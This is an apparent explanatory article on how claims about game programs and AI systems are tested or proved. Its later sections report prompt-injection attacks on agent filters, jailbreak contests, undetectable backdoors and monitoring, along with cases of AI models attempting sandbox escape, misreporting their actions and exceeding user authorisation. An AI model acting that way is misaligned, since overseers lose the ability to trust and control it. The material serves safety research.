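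The adversary played White. At each turn, it chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. This attack again exploits access to a frozen victim, but it needs no training and looks only one reply ahead. In the main tests, the model always chose its most probable output, so repeating an opening would repeat the game. The researchers therefore started 1,000 games from different ten-move openings taken from each model's training data.

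They compared this attack with several weaker ones. In one, White played random legal moves. In another, White played whichever legal move the model itself rated most likely. The table gives the share of games in which the model made an illegal move, for models with ordinary next-token training:

| Training data and opening | Random moves | Model's preferred moves | Illegal-move attack |
|---|---|---|---|
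| 10 million random games, familiar opening | 67% | 17% | 97% |
| 16 million human games, familiar opening | 11% | 29% | About 39% |
| 16 million human games, 60 random opening moves | 50% | 35% | 86% |

On ordinary test games, these models and the others with large training sets had made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. These rates measure how often a model fails on games like those it learned from, and an adversary could still force a failure in almost every game. The model trained on human games looked much safer until the researchers gave it unfamiliar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it tends to steer games back towards familiar positions, which hides gaps in what it has learned about the rules.

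Adding randomness did not protect the models. When they sampled from their four most probable outputs at each step, the attack succeeded in 96% of games against the model trained on ten million random games and in 65% against the one trained on human games, averaged over three runs.

Evidence from inside the models was also a poor guide to soundness. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the positions of the pieces from a model's internal activity. They then attacked the models with moves chosen to confuse the probe. Of the illegal moves that this attack forced from the model trained on ten million random games, 86% were also illegal on the board that the probe read out.

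Balogh and Jelasity tested 24 models, trained on six sets of games with four methods, and found that every one could be made to play illegal moves. Larger training sets made illegal moves harder to induce. All 24 models had the same architecture, with 86 million parameters, so the experiments leave open whether a different or much larger model trained on the same games would be sound.

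## What it took to settle claims about positions

Attacks on Go programs prove that the programs can lose, but researchers still rely on experts and deeper searches to judge which moves were good. For some smaller games and endgames, they have replaced such judgements with proofs.

Game researchers distinguish three kinds of solution. An ultra-weak solution is a proof of the result of perfect play from the starting position, such as Nash's proof for Hex. A weak solution adds a strategy for each side that secures at least this result and needs only a reasonable amount of computing. A strong solution does the same for every legal position.

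### Why a draw needs a strategy for each side

Suppose White plays A or B, Black replies X or Y, and the game ends:

| | Black replies X | Black replies Y |
|---|---|---|
| White plays A | Draw | White wins |
| White plays B | Black wins | White wins |

White can secure at least a draw by playing A. This doesn't prove that the position is a draw, because B might win. The proof also needs a strategy for Black that prevents White from winning. Replying X to either move does this, so the two strategies together prove the draw.

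Alpha-beta search, the standard search method for such proofs, looks for both strategies at once. It tracks the result each side can already secure and skips any line that cannot change the outcome. Here it tries A first and finds the draw. It then tries B, finds that X wins for Black, and stops. B is worse than A whatever the result of Y, so the search needs only three of the four results.

The saving grows with the length of the game. With b moves available at each of d turns, where d is even, the full tree has b^d lines. A strategy tree for one side has only b^(d/2), because that side's moves are fixed. The two strategies share a single line, so a proof of a draw needs at least

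2 × b^(d/2) − 1

lines if no position can arise in two ways. With eight moves at each of 20 turns, this reduces about 10^18 lines to about two billion. Alpha-beta search gets this close only if it always tries the best move first. The alternation is still there, since each strategy has to answer everything the other side might do, and the number of lines still grows exponentially.

### Small Go boards

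Solvers of small Go boards prove the two halves separately. Van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2003), in *Solving Go on small boards*, used alpha-beta search to solve every empty square board up to 5 by 5. Van der Werf and Winands (2009), in *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, extended this to boards with up to 30 points, under Chinese rules without superko. For each board, one search proved that Black could get at least a certain score, and a second proved that White could prevent anything higher:

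| Board | Black wins by | Positions searched for "at least" | Positions searched for "at most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 2 | 695,000 | 826,000 |
| 4 by 6 | 8 | 3.1 billion | 13.2 billion |
| 5 by 5 | 25 | 603 million | Not needed |
| 3 by 10 | At least 6 | 1.3 trillion | Not proved |

On the 5 by 5 board, Black controls all 25 points, so no higher score is possible and one proof is enough. The researchers also solved the 5 by 6 board, which Black wins by four. They found errors in the solutions that human experts had published for several boards.

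The solver kept its intermediate results in a table of about 67 million entries and overwrote old ones. Since it did not save a complete proof, an outsider has to run the search again or write another solver to check the result. Van der Werf and Winands repeated their own runs on a standard machine for all but the largest boards.

The table also introduces a small risk of error, because it identifies positions by numerical codes and two different positions can have the same code. With M positions and N possible codes, the chance that at least two positions share a code is about M²/(2N). The researchers estimated this chance at 4 in 10,000 for a search of 500 billion different positions.

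Larger boards are much harder to solve. University of Alberta course notes list solving all openings on the 6 by 6 board as an open problem and describe search as infeasible on boards 8 by 8 or larger.

### Chess endgame tables

Programs build chess endgame tables by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the end of the game, as Ferguson does for the stone game. Starting from the checkmates, a program marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost one and as lost if every move leads to a won one. When no more positions can be marked, the rest are draws.

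The Syzygy tables, which volunteers extended to seven pieces in 2018, strongly solve all chess positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, except those where a player can still castle. They give results for more than 400 trillion positions and take up about 18 terabytes. A game starts with 32 pieces, so the tables don't directly settle any claims about the opening.

An outsider can check any entry against the entries for the positions one move later, but a table can be wrong even if every entry passes. Suppose one position has a move to a second, and the only legal move in the second leads back to the first. A table that marks the first as won and the second as lost passes the check at both, although the players could repeat these two moves forever. The checker therefore also needs a count of the moves left until the win, which must fall as the winning side makes progress. The Syzygy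 tables store a related count, the number of moves until the next capture or pawn move, neither of which a player can undo.

### Checkers

The proof for checkers combined tables built backward from the end of the game with forward search. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play leads to a draw, and gave a strategy that never loses with either colour. The project began in 1989, and the program completed the last branches on 27 April 2007, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*.

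Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. The researchers first computed the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes of tables. Players must capture when they can, so games quickly reach positions in these tables. A forward search then connected the starting position to the tables. The researchers estimate that this search examined about 10^14 positions, or one for every five million in the game.

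The checkers proof could skip many positions because each half of it fixes one side's moves. Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves. The researchers proved that one of them leads to exactly a draw. For each of the other six, they only had to find a White reply that prevents Black from winning. They needed to solve just 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

Human opinion affected the order of the work but not the proof. For one of Black's opening moves, a White reply would have left a single position to solve. Expert players thought Black was winning in that position, and the program's early analysis agreed, so the researchers chose a different reply that left seven positions to solve. The first reply would also have been enough for the proof.

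The researchers published the proof online but stored only its top part, about ten million positions, because the full tree would have taken tens of terabytes. To follow a line beyond the stored part, a program has to search again, which took about two minutes in 2007. After the researchers removed unnecessary work, the proof had about 3.3 million positions. At two minutes each, searching them all again would have taken one computer more than 12 years.

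Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency, and parts of the computation have been independently confirmed. The team also argues that a single error deep in the tree would be very unlikely to change the final result. This makes the draw more credible, but a wrong entry would still leave a gap in the proof that someone would need to repair.

### Othello

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that Othello is also a draw. The game has about 10^28 possible positions. Takizawa used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the results of about three million positions with 50 empty squares. From these he chose 2,587 whose results would together prove the draw if the estimates were right, and then proved each result. This required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which meant searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions.

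For many positions, it was enough to prove that one side could at least draw, which alpha-beta search can do much faster than it can find the exact winning margin.

Takizawa published the results for these positions, his modified version of Edax and a script that is meant never to lose. The script looks up its moves in the results until 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to search to the end of the game. Some of these searches are slow, and he says his work only just meets the definition of a weak solution.

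An outsider can check any of the 1.5 billion positions by solving it again. At the reported search speed, one 3 GHz processor core would need about 30 seconds for an average position but more than 1,300 years for all of them. Checking a random sample takes much less time, but it only limits the error rate. If 3,000 randomly chosen positions all proved correct, the outsider could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 were wrong, which would still allow for up to about 1.5 million errors.

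Takizawa acknowledges that hardware faults could have caused errors, but he considers this unlikely because most of the computers had error-correcting memory. He says that anyone who finds a mistake can recompute the affected position.

A policy that never loses need not play the best moves. If the opponent blunders, the Othello script may miss the win and only draw, and the checkers proof has the same limitation. Takizawa suggests the name "semi-strong solution" for a program that would always play the best move in the positions it reaches, and leaves finding one for Othello to future work.

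### Proving a policy claim in poker

In poker, researchers have proved how much any opponent could win from one fixed policy. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper, covers a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The researchers' program, Cepheus, improved its policy by playing against itself for 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers. They then froze the policy and computed an exact best response to it.

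Unlike the trained adversaries in Go, an exact best response also gives an upper limit on how much any opponent could win. Searching all of the game's roughly 3 × 10^17 states would be slow, so the researchers used a faster method that uses the game's hidden cards and regular payoffs. They had tested it on small games and against independent calculations for simple policies.

The exploitability of Cepheus was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the basic unit of betting) per hand. To show how small this is, Bowling and colleagues imagine an opponent who plays the best response perfectly for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day. After about 61 million hands, the opponent would still have at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind, because luck changes the result of a single hand by about five big blinds (one standard deviation). The researchers therefore call the game "essentially"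 weakly solved.

The computation also settles a claim about the game itself. Whatever the opponent does, Cepheus wins an average of at least 87.7 thousandths of a big blind per game as the dealer, and loses an average of at most 89.7 thousandths in the other seat. The value of the game to the dealer is therefore between these two figures, just as the two strategies in the small example fixed the result as a draw.

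In the middle of a poker hand, the value of a bet depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, and therefore on how both players have been playing. So the situation doesn't have a single value the way a chess position does.

Earlier poker programs show how little ordinary matches reveal about the worst case. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per game:

| Program | Average loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
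|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus, but a best response would have won almost twice as much from Hyperborean as from Polaris.

### Disputing a move with a deeper search

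Nobody can compute the result of most positions on a full-size Go board, but a deeper search can provide evidence against a particular move. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner of Go programs that searched less or not at all. They added one or two stones, irrelevant by the examiner's evaluation, to positions from recorded games. They then looked for cases where the program under test switched from a good move to one that the examiner rated at least 50 percentage points worse.

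They found such a position in all 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games when KataGo used up to 25 visits, and in 68% of them when it used 50.

The examiner's evaluation is only an estimate. Lan and colleagues note that it can make the same basic mistakes as the program under test, because it also relies on a neural network. To reduce this risk, they made the examiner consider the move it had preferred before they added the stones. They also showed 100 examples to three amateur players. Once they saw the original move, the players could recognise every disputed move as a mistake when the program had played without search, but only 70% when it had searched. The remaining 30% may well have been mistakes, but the only evidence for that was the examiner's evaluation.

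A deeper search refutes a move when it finds a strategy in which every line ends in a finished game or a position with a proven result. Without such a strategy, more search generally makes the verdict more reliable but doesn't prove it; KataGo, for example, still made mistakes after a billion visits.

### Catching an evaluator in a contradiction

Consistency tests can find mistakes without a stronger program. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of chess positions that must have the same value and checked whether an evaluator agreed. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table gives the share of tests in which its two ratings differed by more than the stated amount:

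| Change to the position | More than 0.1 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns or castling | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' positions | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

A contradiction of this kind is a short witness that at least one rating is wrong. Suppose Leela rates two equivalent positions 0.6 and −0.4. Whatever their shared value v is,

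|0.6 − v| + |−0.4 − v| ≥ 1,

so at least one rating is off by 0.5 or more. To check the witness, someone confirms that the positions are equivalent under the rules and runs the evaluator on both. They don't need to know who is winning. The witness refutes the policy claim that this evaluator always rates positions correctly, but it doesn't say which rating is wrong.

Further analysis can sometimes settle whether a rating of a position is correct. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after the move it put Black's chance at 0%. The move let White force checkmate, so the first rating was wrong.

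Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced its contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A method designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more large ones than random sampling did, so there can be many failures even when the rate in random tests is low.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran similar tests on six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Depending on the model, only 1.6% to 10.6% of the pairs received ratings within three pawns of each other. When the researchers described the positions in words instead of standard chess notation, 54.2% to 97.4% of the pairs met the same standard.

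Some of these contradictions were easy to resolve. In 818 answers, a model refused to rate a rotated position because one side supposedly had more than one king. Every position had exactly one king of each colour, so counting the kings was enough to show that these answers were wrong.

Other pairs were weaker evidence because their positions were only approximately equivalent. In 223 of the 500 pairs, castling was possible before the rotation but not after it. Hu and colleagues also asked about each position only once, so some differences may have come from random variation in the models' answers.

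### Why neither method proves a move best

An evaluator can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. One that rates every chess position as 0 would pass all four tests that Leela failed, but it would be useless for choosing a move.

Improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve others. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4's forecasts. When they told the model to consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%. But serious contradictions between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

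A program and a deeper search can also agree because both make the same mistake. Proving that a move is best requires a strategy for each side, and an estimate provides neither strategy, no matter how deep the search that produced it.

The checkers project's program first solved the game by treating every position with a sufficiently high score as won and every position with a sufficiently low score as lost. It then repeatedly raised the threshold and solved the game again, so that fewer positions depended on estimates each time. The result became a proof only when no positions depended on them. In Othello, Takizawa found that much of the computation went into positions that already looked clearly won or lost. Leaving those positions out would have saved a great deal of work, but the conclusion that the game is a draw would then have depended on Edax's estimates.

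## Approving a frozen AI system for release

Before releasing an AI system, a developer has to decide whether it will behave acceptably for every input and every course of events within some scope. This is a policy claim. Write π for the system, x for what users send it, e for everything else that affects it while it runs (such as tool results and chance), and A for the rule that defines acceptable behaviour. The claim is then

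*for all* x and e within the scope, the behaviour of π satisfies A.

The claim that a frozen AI system never fails has the same form as "this Go program never loses". In both cases the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, no longer change. Testers can run a copy as often as they like, and one recorded failure refutes the claim. Unlike the Go program, though, the released AI system may differ from the one tested, and there may be no rules that settle whether it has failed.

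### The tested system and the released one

A released system usually combines a model with tools, memory, hidden instructions, filters and monitors. All of these affect its behaviour, so a tester who leaves one out is testing a different policy.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that how well a filter protects an AI agent can depend on the model the agent runs on. The paper studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a hotel review. A filter called PIGuard tries to remove these instructions before the agent sees them. The paper's automated attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases when PIGuard protected an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but in only 4.6% when the agent ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash. A claim about how well PIGuard works is therefore incomplete unless it names the agent's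 model.

The length of the task matters too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused its employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-release tests had not captured. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step. The chance of at least one such action is 0.01% in a test of ten steps and 9.5% in a task of 10,000 steps.

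OpenAI concluded that tests should match real use in the kind and length of tasks, and turned observed failures into new tests. It found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But such tests cover only the kinds of failure that someone has already seen, and retraining the Go program KataGo against known attacks did not stop new ones.

An approval also covers only one version of the system. A developer who changes the weights or adds a tool needs new evidence. Memory causes a similar problem even without an update, because stored content becomes part of the system's input. The approval's scope then has to include everything the system might store.

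### Deciding what counts as a failure

Some failures are easy to recognise. A log shows whether an agent contacted a forbidden server, and a program can check whether the agent made a particular payment. Ma and colleagues score their tests this way, by checking whether the agent carried out the attacker's chosen action.

Even then, someone has to know which actions were wrong. In one of the researchers' cases, a user asked an agent to pay a bill, and the agent paid the account named on it. This was a failure only because an attacker had altered the bill. The researchers knew about the alteration because they had made it themselves, but someone reading the agent's log in real use would have to find out where the bill came from.

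Other judgements depend on what could happen next, such as whether a plan would have worked or whether software is secure against every attack. The rule A then contains a position claim, so the check again involves alternating between "there is" and "for every".

In a bounded game, the claim that a fast, deterministic program never loses is in coNP, because replaying one lost game is enough to refute it. A single position can also refute the claim that the program never plays a losing move when it has a winning one, but the checker then has to establish that the program's move loses and that another move wins. Deciding this second claim is PSPACE-complete, even if its scope contains only one position, since it is then a claim about that position.

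Evaluators often use a language model as a judge. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that judges that score single responses for safety are difficult to verify. There is often no correct answer to compare the score with, people disagree about what is unsafe, and the same score can mean different things in different contexts. The researchers instead have the judge choose the better of two responses. This gives a more reliable signal for training, but it can't establish that a response is acceptable, because the judge picks a winner even when both responses are harmful.

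The definition of acceptable behaviour also has to include being useful, because a system that does nothing will satisfy most safety rules. Ma and colleagues cite tests of CaMeL, a defence that restricts what an agent may do, on coding, shopping and everyday errands. No attack succeeded with any of the models, but the agents also completed none of the users' tasks.

### Never, below a rate or below a threshold

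OpenAI's release policy aims to reduce risk and does not promise that a model will never fail. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model with Critical capability, it must also do this during development.

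Other wordings are similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes developers' policies as ways to keep risks at an "acceptable level". Anthropic's own policy, revised in 2026, provides for a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the policy's basic design as flexibility and a "strong argument". He concludes that the policy rests mainly on trust, since Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

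One failure refutes the claim that a system never fails, but it refutes the claim that the system's risk is acceptable only if it is serious enough to exceed the limit by itself. To test the weaker claim, evaluators need to know how likely each kind of failure is, how bad it would be and how much risk is too much. If the release criteria don't define acceptable risk, people can agree on all the test results and still disagree about the release.

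A single demonstration can prove that a model has a dangerous capability. It is harder to prove that a model has not reached a capability threshold, because that claim covers every way of prompting the model and every tool someone might give it. OpenAI acted without such proof in the case of GPT-6 Astra, its main model of autumn 2026. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports.

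OpenAI's leaders later proposed industry-wide thresholds. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also measures a model's capability rather than its behavior.

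According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. This refutes the claim that the model never tries to escape. Whether 1.5% is low enough for release depends on how many times people will run the model, how reliably the sandbox contains it and what it could do if it escaped.

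The claims closest to "never" come from an outside assessment. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, which it calls subversion. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

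- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

One log entry would refute the claim about internal use, and one test run would refute the claim about strong tests. The claim about detection is harder to refute, because the assessors have to find a case that the monitors missed.

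Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo removes it, readers might learn that a failure occurred without being able to check the evidence.

### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI set out how they might apply to AI in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects that making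 them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover training and not deployment. The weights change throughout training, so there is no single frozen policy to approve. A safety case for training has to show that the procedure is safe whatever policies it produces. OpenAI therefore recommends removing flawed tasks that reward cheating, isolating the models, keeping tamper-proof logs and pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

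It also calls for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to block a run if this happens too often. A fixed policy can respond differently to inputs that look like tests. If it does, good test results are weak evidence of how it will respond to other inputs.

OpenAI's review process makes it easier to stop a run than to approve one. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another staff member must look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissent report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must begin its plan for pausing all affected runs.

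thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the list a large improvement but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the reliance on listing risks. A developer can answer every risk on a list and still be caught out by one that nobody listed, and the claim it needs covers every course of events. He also wants an attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it.

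### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

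Jain described the problem as one of degree and compared the model with one OpenAI had already released. This suggests OpenAI was applying a threshold. If the standard had been that a model must never make a false report, a single one in testing would have been enough to block release, whatever the earlier model had done. The decision also applied only to this version. OpenAI hopes to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and release later versions, each of which will be a new policy.

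OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's wider process. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. Reviewers decide whether the "combined protections are sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone, because in July hundreds of its agents got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test.

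When several protections work together, one model failure refutes a claim about the model but may not refute a claim about the whole system. If a model misbehaves in one run in 100 and a monitor misses one such run in 100, both fail together in one run in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. An attacker will look for inputs where they are not independent, so testers have to attack the combined system as well as each part.

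### Bounties and independent tests

Ma and colleagues compared the fixed attacks supplied with a test with an adaptive attack that uses another language model to revise its attempts. The attacker receives only the success rate of each attempt, with no information about which defence the agent uses, and gets six revisions for each goal.

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini in 389 test cases. If these cases had been independent samples of everything an attacker might try, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.8%. But an adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases. The 0.8% bound is valid for attacks like those in the test, but an attacker can choose different ones.

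Finding one attack that does better is enough to prove that a score on fixed attacks overstates a defence's protection. The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one in a few comparisons, partly because Ma and colleagues required its text to differ from every attack it started from. These weaker results don't show that the defences are safer, since a real attacker can use whichever attack works.

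*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic designed to stop its model from giving out dangerous information. Invited testers tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week, with eight questions. Four people got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

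*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger contest in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their operators' rules.

| Claim under test | Attempts | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype filters have no universal jailbreak | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | None |
| Anthropic's newer filters stop anyone from passing all eight levels | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed |
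| 22 agents follow their operators' rules | 1.8 million attacks | More than 60,000 |
| PIGuard protects GPT-4o-mini from fixed attacks | 389 cases | None |
| PIGuard protects GPT-4o-mini from adaptive attacks | 389 cases, after six revisions per goal | 28.0% of cases |

Anthropic's two contests tested different policies, so the public's success in breaking one does not show that the other, a prototype, had the same weakness. The prototype refused many harmless questions, which made it harder to break but less suitable for release.

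OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biological safety questions, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026). Participants had to keep their findings confidential, so outsiders can't tell from their silence whether anyone succeeded.

### Failures that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some failures are easy to check but infeasible to find. In the paper's scenario, a customer hires a contractor to train a classifier. A dishonest contractor can add a backdoor, a hidden feature that changes the classifier's answer whenever the input contains a secret signal.

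The first construction plants a backdoor using digital signatures, codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered network changes its answer if one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and otherwise behaves exactly like the honest network. A single input with a valid signature is a short witness that the backdoor exists, and a tester can check it by running the network once. But a tester who can only run the network would have to forge a signature to find such an input. If the signature scheme is secure, any efficient search has only a negligible chance of succeeding.

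Someone who can read the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. The second construction prevents this for a simpler kind of network, built on randomly generated features. The contractor tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient method can distinguish the result from an untampered network, even with all the weights and the training data. This proof does not cover modern language models, and neither construction is evidence that any released model has a backdoor.

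The result still limits what testing can establish. Two networks can give the same results on every feasible test even though one of them fails on some input close to each ordinary input. To tell them apart, an approver needs other evidence, such as trustworthy records of who trained the network and how.

### Certified robustness

A certificate replaces the search for failures with a proof, but so far only for narrow claims. Certificates for image classifiers, for example, typically guarantee that changing an image by less than a certain amount will not alter the classifier's answer.

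One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p₁ a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and p₂ an upper limit on the probability of the next. The answer cannot change within a distance of

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, then r is 0.64. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, changing one pixel from black to white is already a distance of 1, so this certificate would not cover it. The program also estimates p₁ and p₂ from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Exact methods avoid this uncertainty but are too expensive for large, complex models.

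A certificate guarantees that small changes to an input will not change the system's answer, but it does not show that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, always with a probability of 0.75. Every answer gets a certificate, even though the classifier is useless. If an attacker has altered an image before it reaches the system and the answer is wrong as a result, the certificate guarantees that small changes to the altered image will not correct it.

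Certificates also cover only the kind of change they measure. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels and fall outside the guarantee. Cullen and colleagues warn that developers who trust a certificate too much may neglect other protections, and that attackers who can see certificates can use them to guide their search. But a valid certificate doesn't depend on finding attacks, so it rules out even a backdoor that no search could find, as long as the change is within its radius.

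CaMeL and a newer system, ROPE, offer a different kind of guarantee for AI agents. They track where information comes from and block sensitive actions that depend on untrusted sources. Ma and colleagues explain that rewording an attack cannot defeat this protection if the rules are correct. Someone still has to write those rules and decide correctly which sources an agent may trust for each action. In tests with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, attacks on ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time on every type of task. Some of the AutoDojo researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

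### Forecasting rare failures

A developer making a claim about how often a system fails can try to predict failures too rare to appear in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the probability p that a particular prompt will produce a harmful answer. If that answer is a specific text, they can calculate p from the model's token probabilities, even if the model would almost never produce it in a test.

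They then take the prompts with the highest values of p and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts. Their method assumes that, among these prompts, the logarithm of the share above a given p falls linearly with −ln(−ln p). Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. This tenfold drop in the share of prompts divides −ln p by 1.5. If the pattern continues, one prompt in a million will have a p of at least 6.5%. A developer who tested only 1,000 prompts could easily have seen no harmful answers.

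Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of several kinds of harmful behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the team had tested. The method uses near misses, which a simple count of failures ignores. But the forecast is an extrapolation, not an upper limit, and it works only if later prompts resemble the tested ones. They may not if the system is put to a new use or an attacker searches for prompts that cause harmful behaviour.

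### How much failed attacks can justify

Few release claims have a complete proof, so developers have to decide how much weight to give to failed attacks. One argument for relying on them is that the difficulty of finding an exploit helps protect the system. If skilled testers have more access than outsiders, work longer than outsiders are likely to and still find nothing, the system is probably safe from most outsiders for some time.

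Such a result is more convincing if the same attack works on an unprotected system. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases against GPT-4o-mini without a defence, but in only 7.7% when a defence called Progent restricted the agent's actions. The attack could clearly find failures, so the drop is evidence that Progent helped.

The opposing view is that failed attacks measure only the attackers' effort and skill. Experiments with DataFilter, another filter, support this. On GPT-4o-mini, four earlier adaptive methods succeeded in at most 5.7% of cases, a fixed attack in 12.6% and the new adaptive attack in 33.4%. Evaluators who had used only the four earlier methods would have reported about a sixth of the new attack's success rate. Those methods had a smaller budget than their designers normally use, which is another reason to consider the attackers' effort when interpreting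 such rates.

It is also hard to know when to stop searching for failures. Against PIGuard, the new attack's success rate was 26.0% after two revisions, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve, so a longer search might have found more. When Ma and colleagues told the attacker why each attempt had failed and how PIGuard had scored it, the success rate fell to 23.4%, because the revised attacks got past the filter more often but were worse at influencing the agent.

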